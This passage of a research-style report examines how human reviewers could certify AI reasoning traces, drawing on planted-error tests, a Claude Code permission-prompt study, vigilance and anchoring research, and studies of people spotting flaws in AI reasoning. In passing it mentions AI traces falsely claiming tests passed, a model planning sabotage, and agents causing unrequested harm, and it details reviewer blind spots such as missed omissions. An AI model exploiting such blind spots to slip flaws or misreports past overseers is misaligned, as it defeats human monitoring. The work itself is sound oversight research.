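The 1988 law also requires tests of each screener's proficiency, which raised the question of whether screeners perform the same in a test as at work. By law, testing should take place in normal working conditions as far as practicable. The regulations allowed two hours for ten slides, or five an hour, although the workload limit lets screeners read 12.5 an hour. Two consumer groups sued in 1993, and a court ordered the government to reconsider. CMS received about 760 comments on a proposal to speed up the test, nearly all opposed. Commenters objected that a test is more stressful than ordinary work and contains far more abnormal slides. The government won an appeal in 1996 and later withdrew the proposal.

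The commenters had a point, but their point also implies that passing such a test is weak evidence of how well someone performs in routine work. Hiding known abnormal slides in the normal workload is a better measure. *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020) reports that at least two laboratories in Wales did this to test their rapid reviewers.

Planted slides need a reliable answer key. Old negative slides from patients who later developed cancer don't provide one on their own, although American laboratories already have to re-examine up to five years of them after finding a serious abnormality. In *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023) mixed 374 such slides from Poland with 866 others and gave them to three pathologists, each with more than 30 years' experience. A majority found abnormal cells in only 55% of the 374 and agreed that 24% were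 truly negative. Each pair of pathologists agreed on 51% to 64% of these slides. The pathologists also called 24% of the ordinary negative slides abnormal, perhaps partly because they knew the subject of the audit.

It is easier to plant errors in reasoning traces than in smears. A certifier can take a correct derivation, reverse a sign and have a model continue from the mistake, so that the later steps don't reveal it. She then knows what is wrong and where. She should also use real flaws that other evidence has exposed, such as a claim that all tests passed when the log shows a failure, because artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. She needs enough errors of each type to measure separately how often reviewers catch them, since a reviewer who catches wrong signs may overlook a dishonest plan.

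Ten planted errors are enough to identify a reviewer who isn't reading, because someone with a sensitivity of 40% would miss all ten only 0.6% of the time. Measuring sensitivity takes more of them. Ruling out a 1% flaw rate at 40% sensitivity requires 748 clean traces. Adding 83 traces with planted errors would make one trace in ten a plant, raise the reading time from 153 hours to about 170, and let the certifier measure the reviewer's sensitivity to within about ten percentage points. If the reviewer caught 40% of the plants and flagged nothing else, the certifier could rule out flaw rates above a limit somewhere between 0.8% and 1.3%. The certifier could also correct an observed flag rate for misses using the reviewer's own record rather than a figure from another laboratory.

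With so many planted flaws, the reviewer sees flaws far more often than she would in ordinary traces, and may become more alert. This would spoil a one-off test, because her sensitivity would fall again once the plants were gone. It is less of a problem if the certifier plants the same proportion in every batch, because the reviewer then works under the conditions in which her sensitivity was measured. If the certifier also showed her the missed plants after each batch, she would have about 50 examples to learn from, compared with the three a year that the screener in the earlier example gets from rechecks.

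## Reviewer attention when errors are rare: the Claude Code study

In 2026, Anthropic commissioned a planted-error test on more than a thousand people. It concerned Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says such prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, the company replaced the prompts with an automated check by default for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change and reported the test's results.

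### One dangerous command among routine prompts

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

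The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed in each direction, and the rest of this table is calculated from those counts.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
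| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so their misses were not independent of the check's. This is probably because some commands looked less alarming than others. Combining the testers' blocks with the check's would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't mean they are careless, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all prompts too. But an approval provides little assurance that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, the rate at which testers approved the planted command. An approved command then has a 0.89% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% before review.

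Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. But each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth, so part of the drop may reflect which testers remained rather than a loss of attention.

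Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The company also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found serious harm of this kind in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The sessions came from real projects, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

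### How far the result applies to expert reviewers

An expert who read traces as inattentively as the average tester would need about 2,200 clean traces, or 450 hours of reading, to rule out a 1% flaw rate. She would probably do better. A command is a line or two of code that a person can approve in a second, while a trace is a long text that includes its own explanation. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a deleted file would not have harmed them. Permission prompts often arrive in the middle of a project, when the user wants to get on with something else, whereas the expert's only job is to read.

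Users seem to review longer text more carefully. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. This is mildly encouraging, because a plan is more like a reasoning trace than a command is. But users may reject a sound plan because they want something else, and nobody planted flaws in the plans to see how many users would notice.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its users review badly, since it was justifying a change to its product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the company's, Willison (2026) accepts that users review badly and calls confirmation fatigue real, but asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

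The average may also hide large differences between people. A 13.6% block rate could mean that every tester catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one tester in seven reads everything and the others read nothing. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because each tester saw only one planted command. The difference matters to a certifier, who in the second case could test each reviewer with about ten planted errors and hire only the careful readers.

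### Whether attention fades

Psychologists call a fall in detection over time a vigilance decrement. The idea dates from the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines after about half an hour on duty and aircraft after about 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after 30 minutes. Concern about fatigue still shapes workload limits for smear screeners and break rules for airport baggage screeners.

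*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a simple remedy for reader fatigue in English breast screening. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35. If both go through a batch in the same order, both may be tired when they reach the last few women. If one goes backwards, each woman should get at least one fresh reader. The trial randomly assigned batches to the same order or opposite orders at 46 screening centres, and covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

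Readers working in opposite orders found cancer in 0.88% of women, compared with 0.87% for readers working in the same order. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which rules out a gain of more than about one extra cancer per 2,500 women. The result was the same in the 16 centres where the software hid the first reader's decision from the second. In most centres the second reader could look up that decision, which might have hidden a benefit.

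The remedy could have failed because there was no fatigue to counter, or because batches that take 20 to 30 minutes are too short to produce it. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's data to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also counted cancers found in the three years after screening to estimate how many the readers had missed. Over these long runs, the readers' sensitivity did not fall. Their average time per woman dropped from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they wanted to recall for more tests dropped from 4.7% to 3.2%, with nearly all of that reduction coming from fewer false alarms.

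One possible explanation is that readers become more reluctant to flag anything as a session goes on, but start out so cautious that the change does no harm. At the beginning they recalled nearly 5% of women, when fewer than 1% had cancer, so they could dismiss many weak suspicions without missing a cancer. Readers who start out less cautious might miss some cancers. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists found that over the first 100 cases false alarms fell by 19% and detected cancers by 5%, although the radiologists may have put off difficult cases or received them in a different order.

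The English readers also controlled their own pace and breaks, and a mammogram, unlike a radar blip, stays on the screen until the reader has finished. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, performance declined over time only when the workload was high. Permission prompts are closer to radar because they arrive whenever the agent needs permission, but reading traces is closer to mammography, so a certifier has little reason to impose a rigid limit on session length. She can let experts choose their own breaks, plant errors at random points in each session, and check whether the experts miss the later ones more often.

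### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search pictures somewhat like airport X-rays for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers have since found the same effect in searches for driving hazards, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms.

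Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. In Fleck and Mitroff's 2007 paper, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, 20 young adults looked for tools among pictures of other objects. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
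| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People who had pressed "absent" hundreds of times often noticed a tool just as they pressed "absent" again. A user who approves a command by reflex may likewise notice a problem while approving it, but by then the command has run. Someone certifying traces has time to go back if the procedure lets her reopen a trace she has passed.

Slips of this kind are less likely in radiology, where a reader spends much longer on each image. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, planted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without in the routine work of a hospital with 14 participating radiologists, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where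 half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory cases were a test. But a certifier who tests experts on a set of traces in which half are flawed would face the same differences. If her reviewer catches 88% of the flaws in the test and 70% at work, she will ask for 339 clean traces to rule out a 1% flaw rate with 95% confidence, when she needs 427. With 339, her confidence will be 91%. The error is modest in this case but grows as the gap between test and work widens.

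Reviewers may be much more likely to miss flaws that are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff in which people played a game that involved searching for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They seemed to adjust to the frequency of each item separately. A trace reviewer who often sees algebra mistakes might therefore stay alert to those and still overlook the one trace in 10,000 in which a model plans sabotage.

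A person can miss more targets because she has become worse at recognising them, or because she demands more evidence before she reports one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards demanding more evidence, but no consistent loss of ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean journals favoured striking results, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The direction of the effect seems secure, but these problems make its size less certain.

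If the main problem is that reviewers are reluctant to flag errors, a certifier can ask her reviewer to report weaker suspicions and have a second expert check them. Checking false alarms takes time, but the extra work is manageable when the sample is a few hundred traces.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every item whether they were right made the shift larger, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Feedback after a block of items had no clear effect, though the evidence comes from a single publication. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. A reviewer could begin each session with a few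 traces, half of them flawed, and learn the answers before starting the real sample. Planting errors in the real sample is mainly a way to measure her performance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known targets did not raise sensitivity above that of double screening.

Rarity probably contributed to the result of the Claude Code study, since a tester might see dozens of harmless prompts before the dangerous one, but it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Volunteers and radiologists missed about 30% of targets that appeared 1% of the time, while the testers missed the dangerous prompt 86% of the time. Unlike the volunteers and radiologists, who were searching for targets, the testers were busy coding, and many may not have read the prompt at all.

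### Physicians working with a failing AI

A reviewer with an AI assistant also has to notice whether the assistant still works. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of the 48 said unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

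If the AI was wrong every time in the last stage, anyone who always followed it would have scored zero, so the physicians must have overruled it in more than half the cases. They corrected many individual errors without concluding that the system had failed.

Some of the physicians had to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. This did not help overall, and in the last stage they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The experiment was small and covered one skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. Still, the result counts against relying on an initial judgment alone as protection. Unlike a blind reviewer, a physician who judges first can change her mind once she sees the AI's answer. A certifier who uses an AI assistant should therefore record the expert's first verdict and compare it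 with her final one, which would also show how often she drops a correct finding after seeing the assistant's answer.

### AI support in Swedish breast screening

Working with AI can also make experts better at finding what they are looking for. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI sorted the examinations by risk and helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read each low- or intermediate-risk examination and two read each high-risk one.

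| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures for cancers found at screening come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that also reports a 44% reduction in reading work. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 found at screening. The number that surfaced between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would not have surfaced before the next screening, so patients may benefit less than the rise in sensitivity suggests.

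The Swedish AI worked, which is the most obvious difference from the heart-sound experiment. Nobody made it worse during the trial, so the trial does not show that radiologists would have noticed if it had failed. The two results are compatible, because experts who benefit from a good assistant can still be poor at recognising when an assistant is bad.

Researchers in the Swedish programme also compared thousands of women with a control group and counted the cancers that surfaced later, rather than depending on individual radiologists to judge the AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, reports that researchers in trials of this design set the AI's risk threshold to preserve the programme's past sensitivity. A certifier needs a similar check on any monitor that sorts traces for her experts. One physician who sees a few dozen cases may be unable to tell bad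 luck from a broken assistant, but a record of the assistant's performance on planted errors across all reviewers could show the difference within days.

Sorting traces by risk may also make flaws less rare for the experts who look for them. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 traces are flawed, and a monitor puts 10,000 traces in a high-risk group that contains 800 of the flaws. Experts who read that group will find a flaw in 8% of traces instead of 1%, which should make them more willing to report one. But the other 90,000 traces contain only 200 flaws, or one in 450. Experts who sample only from those traces are looking for flaws that the monitor missed, and people miss the most when flaws are this rare. Mixing traces from both groups, as the Broiler Chicken order does with documents, would help experts stay alert.

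## Whether readers notice flaws in AI reasoning, and what anchors them

Three recent experiments asked people to judge the written reasoning of AI models, which is much closer to what a certifier would review than permission prompts, mammograms or heart sounds. Hardly any of the participants were experts in the subject they were judging, so the detection rates are a poor guide to how well experts would do in their own fields. The experiments are more useful for comparing how often readers notice different kinds of flaw and for learning what sways their judgment.

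### Missing steps are the hardest to notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 American crowd workers one item each. Each item contained a picture and a short description of a social situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. Workers first judged whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

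The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for errors, then altered one step in most of the items. To create an omission, they deleted a step that mattered to the verdict and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. To create a contradiction, they rewrote a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one. To create a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported. They also varied the verdict so that it matched the scenario set's label in half the items.

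| Reasoning shown | Workers who reported an error | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details because the reader has to know what should have been there. Some workers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which is often reasonable in a moral argument, so the 39.4% may understate how well people spot gaps that matter. But omissions were the most common error when GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, graded untampered reasoning from six models.

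The six AI checkers had the same weakness, catching between 30% and 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. Checkers caught 31% of omissions when given a general request to look for errors and 79% when the prompt described each type of error, with false alarms at 20% in both cases. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, they caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound reasoning. Park and colleagues didn't test such instructions on people. A certifier could try asking her reviewers to list the premises a conclusion needs before they read the trace, and then to look for each one.

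Suppose that 1% of traces are flawed, every flaw is an omission, and a reviewer performs like these crowd workers. If she reads 299 traces, she has about a 69% chance of flagging at least one flawed trace, compared with 95% for a perfect reader. On average, she will flag about 46 sound traces and only one flawed one. Even if the certifier knew her rates of misses and false alarms exactly and corrected for them, the 95% range around the estimated flaw rate would extend about 17 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be useful.

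A second expert could recheck the 47 or so flagged traces. If she is no better than the first at spotting omissions, their misses are independent, and a flaw counts only when both report it, the chance of confirming at least one flaw falls to about 37%. She should do better if the first reviewer tells her where the gap seems to be.

### Agreement with the verdict and a confident tone

Workers who agreed with a verdict reported fewer errors in the reasoning behind it. The correlation was weak (−0.29), and the causation could run in either direction, since someone who spots an error has good reason to reject the verdict. The comparison between right and wrong verdicts is better evidence, because the researchers controlled which verdict each worker saw.

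Workers reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was wrong, but they also reported more in the unaltered reasoning. The gap in error reports between contradictory and unaltered reasoning was 51 percentage points when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong. For omissions, the gap shrank from 27 points to 21. Disagreement with the verdict seems to have made people more willing to object without making them much better at telling good reasoning from bad. Some of the objections to unaltered reasoning may have been fair, because an argument for a wrong moral verdict may well contain a weak step that the researchers did not count as an error.

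A certifier who reviews a leading model will mostly read traces that end in correct answers, so the figures for right verdicts fit her situation better. With a sensitivity of 31% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, a reviewer of 299 traces would have about a 60% chance of flagging an omission and would also raise about 12 false alarms.

Workers who missed an error gave nearly the same ratings as those who had read unaltered reasoning. Their agreement averaged 4.08, compared with 4.21, and their trust averaged 3.12, compared with 3.23. In 27.5% of the omission cases, the worker missed the error and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, about twice the share for contradictions or hallucinations.

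Tone had a smaller effect. The researchers wrote hedged versions of the reasoning, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident versions, with words such as "definitely". Workers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged items, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These averages appear to include unaltered reasoning, since the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone average 58%. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. But confidence had its strongest effect on omissions, which workers were already likely to miss. Confident wording had no clear effect on agreement or trust.

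### Whether traces make wrong answers more convincing

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an argument but usually couldn't check its conclusion. They showed each of 125 high-school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

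The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the full reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and a third saw summaries of those traces. The fourth saw an argument for each answer, which another model wrote afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accurate judgments |
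|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. The results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Traces raised the acceptance of correct answers by nearly 15 percentage points and left the acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Another table in the paper, which pools all the judgments, gives a rise from 61% to 76% for correct answers and implies a rise from about 53% to 55% for wrong ones. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were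 wrong, fell from 47.3% without a trace to 41.9% with one.

The conclusion fits the one-sided arguments a little better, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. But each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments. Even if each person's eight judgments are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the effect of traces on wrong answers extends about 14 points either way. Traces could therefore have misled people by an amount the study was too small to detect. The rise in acceptance of correct answers could also be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

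The participants' ratings are better evidence that a trace can mislead. They accepted 87% of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but only 36% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were also less accurate when they found the trace helpful (56% compared with 67%). They seem to have treated a trace that made sense to them as a sign that the answer was right. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often, 83% of the time compared with 56.5% for the traces, although the model that wrote those arguments played no part in reaching the answers. A reviewer's feeling that she understands how the model reasoned is therefore weak evidence that the trace is faithful.

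### Why arguments on both sides helped

People who saw arguments both for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. This is probably because a trace mostly gives reasons for the answer it reaches. A reader who can't solve the problem herself has little to weigh against those reasons unless a counterargument gives her a specific objection to assess. Palod and colleagues compare this to peer review, in which an editor weighs a referee's account of a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

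The benefit was clearest among participants who thought they could solve a problem with more time. In this group, 64% of judgments were accurate with arguments on both sides, compared with 47% with answers alone and 62% with traces. An expert working through a large sample might be in a similar position, although she would know much more than a high-school graduate.

With arguments on both sides, people rejected more wrong answers than with traces, but also more correct ones, and were no more accurate overall. A certifier should usually accept that tradeoff, since false alarms are easier to correct than misses. The certifier could have a model write the strongest case it can against each sampled trace. However, the model may overlook the real flaw, particularly if it is an omission, and the reviewer may then check only the points the model raised.

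### Short, tidy traces and long, messy ones

The layout of reasoning may also affect what readers notice. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through university class announcements and showed them GPT-5's solutions to short arithmetic, logic and factual research problems. Participants saw each problem in six formats, some with a planted miscalculation or false premise.

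| Format | Preferred overall | Planted errors located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, little reasoning | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A reusable template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

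The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for locating errors. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms.

The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are very uncertain. They are consistent with two false alarms among 26 sound traces and five among 24, a difference of three people. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance, but the formats did not contain the same errors. In the factual problems, the researchers planted errors in only two of the six formats. Lim and colleagues give a certifier good reason not to choose a format based on which one reviewers like. She could instead plant the same errors in each format to see which works best.

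She should also expect a sensitivity far below 95% on real traces. The solutions averaged about four steps, and none of the planted errors was an omission. By contrast, *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) divided 13 traces into sentences for a study of error diagnosis, and those traces averaged 156 sentences each.

As part of that study, nine experienced users of reasoning models looked for errors in an example trace. The researchers hadn't chosen them for expertise in the subject. Several complained that the trace was too long and lacked a summary, and four said they couldn't connect its premises to its conclusions. Models often abandon an approach or revise an earlier claim, so the support for a statement may be dozens of sentences away. The users also read in different ways. One began by judging the model's plan, another looked for key assumptions and results,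 and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself. A certifier who wants every sampled trace read in full should say so, because reviewers may otherwise examine different parts of the same trace.

Chen and colleagues then built a tool that marks suspect sentences and draws links from each claim to its premises. It found 80% of the flawed sentences in a test, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were flawed. Sixteen other people used the tool and rated it highly for locating errors, though the study doesn't show how many errors they would have found without it.

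One of them used it to trace an error in DeepSeek-R1's answer to a baseball question. The model first recalled a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established in later steps without finding any new evidence for it. A reviewer who skims such a trace from the end would see only the confident version.

### How a first figure pulls later judgments

A reader may see a trace's verdict, its tone and the plan at the top before she has formed her own view. Psychologists call it anchoring when a figure, an answer or an earlier verdict that someone sees first draws their later judgment towards it. The evidence here comes from professionals. *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing* (Joyce and Biddle, 1981) reports experiments that tested whether auditors weigh evidence as probability theory requires or start from a number they have seen and adjust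 it.

Collins's *Heuristics in corporate decision making* describes a question put to two groups of auditors. One group considered whether there was significant fraud by executives at more than 10 in every 1,000 companies that the largest accounting firms audited. The other considered whether the figure was more than 200 in 1,000. Both groups then gave their own estimates. The first group's estimates were about a third as large as the second's, although neither number contained any information about fraud.

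In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Bazerman reports a similar result from asking his students a version of the question. Students who see 10 give estimates about half as large as those who see 200. Most think 10 is too low or 200 is too high, and most say the number did not affect their answer. A reviewer's claim that she ignored a figure in her file is therefore weak evidence that it did not influence her.

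One explanation for anchoring is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Another, called selective accessibility, is that the anchor brings to mind reasons it might be right, which then guide the search for evidence. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, tested the second explanation on 59 senior auditors from a Big Four firm. The auditors examined a company that had overstated its gross profit by $1 million. Before estimating what the profit should be, 31 of them saw the company's own figure of $20.0 million. Their estimates averaged $19.7 million. The other 28 made their estimates from earlier years' accounts and saw the company's figure afterwards. Their estimates averaged $18.1 million.

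Every auditor then received the same five possible explanations for the rise in profit, along with the results of an audit test for each. Of the auditors who had seen the company's figure first, only 13% identified the real cause, compared with 54% of the others. Even among auditors who ranked the right test as most relevant, only two of six in the first group named the right cause, compared with 14 of 16 in the other group. The auditors who saw the figure first also gave more credit to explanations under which it was correct, which fits selective accessibility.

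This result is more encouraging for forming a view first than the heart-sound experiment, where making an initial judgment didn't protect physicians overall. But the tasks were very different, and the auditors had to investigate a discrepancy rather than accept or reject an answer.

Anchors can also affect how people interpret a sample. Kinney and Uecker found results consistent with anchoring when auditors judged, without calculating, what a sample implied about a whole set of records. The AICPA used their findings in drafting its standard on audit sampling. A certifier can avoid this form of anchoring by calculating the upper limit on the flaw rate instead of estimating it intuitively.

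Training is less clearly helpful. Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021), in *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, found that anchoring was weaker among Swiss auditors who knew about it, but people who have studied such biases may differ in other ways. Röseler (2024) reports three replications of earlier experiments, with 657 participants in total, that found no evidence that a warning reduces anchoring. Hiding the anchor from reviewers is safer than relying on training.

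### Anchors in a certifier's file

A file for reviewing AI reasoning could anchor the reviewer with an AI monitor's risk score for each trace, an earlier reviewer's judgment that the trace is sound, or the developer's estimate of the flaw rate. None of these helps her decide whether a step follows from the one before, so she can do without them until she has recorded her verdict, as in the blind review of documents in the Broiler Chicken case.

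A developer's claim that fewer than 0.1% of its traces are flawed could influence a reviewer even if she regards it as marketing. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges considered the same criminal case with a prosecutor's demand for a sentence of either 34 or 12 months. The judges who saw the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, although a computer science student had made both demands.

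It is harder to say whether reviewers should see past results. A reviewer who knows that the last certificate reported a flaw rate of 0.2% may be inclined to dismiss her fourth suspected flaw in 300 traces. But Presutti (1995), in *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement*, found that the previous year's results seemed to weaken anchoring by making auditors less confident that the error rate in their sample was acceptable for the whole. The certifier could use past results to plan the sample size and interpret the findings without showing those past results to the people who read the traces. The certifier could treat the tolerable flaw rate the same way, since it has no bearing on whether a particular trace is flawed.

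The model's answer is the hardest anchor to remove. The certifier can delete it from the end of a trace, but the earlier reasoning leads towards it and often states it several times. A reviewer could instead solve the problem, or at least outline what a sound solution must contain, before she opens the trace. She would then have her own expectation, as the auditors who estimated the profit first did, and a list to help her notice missing steps. This would take much longer than reading the trace, and she could do it only for problems within her expertise.

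## Physicists and mathematicians checking AI derivations

Experts can work through a derivation in their own field, but they still have to agree on whether it contains a flaw. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 AI solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all 79 in numbered steps. The models made all the errors themselves, as the researchers planted none.

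Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, recording whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first to contain a false statement. Separately, two AI models debated all 237 and produced their own labels. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning.

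### How often experts agree

Before the main study, six annotators independently judged the same 18 solutions. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed, and how often the physicists and the AI process later agreed.

| Judgment | Pairs of annotators in the pilot | Physicists and AI process |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 93% | 96% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 86% | 79% |
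| Which step contains the first error | 43% | 51% |

Suppose that two reviewers agree on 86% of traces, make their mistakes independently, and are equally likely to misjudge a sound trace and a flawed one. Each must then misjudge about 7.6% of traces. A sample of 299 traces with a 1% flaw rate would contain about three flawed traces. One reviewer would flag nearly all of them, along with about 23 sound ones.

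If the certifier counts only the traces that both reviewers flag, she keeps an average of 2.6 flawed traces and 1.7 sound ones. The reviewers may have objected to different steps in those sound traces, so their agreement is weak evidence of an error. If she also requires them to name the same step, almost no sound traces remain, but she loses more than half of the real flaws, because reviewers in the pilot named the same step only 43% of the time. She would do better to collect the two verdicts separately and then have the reviewers compare their objections. Some disagreements will be easy to settle, because an error often develops over neighbouring steps. Agreement in the pilot rose to 64% when answers one step apart counted as the same.

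The annotators also rated each solution's coherence, but 92% of the ratings were identical, and the researchers dropped the question. A certifier will probably learn little from asking experts for a general impression of a trace.

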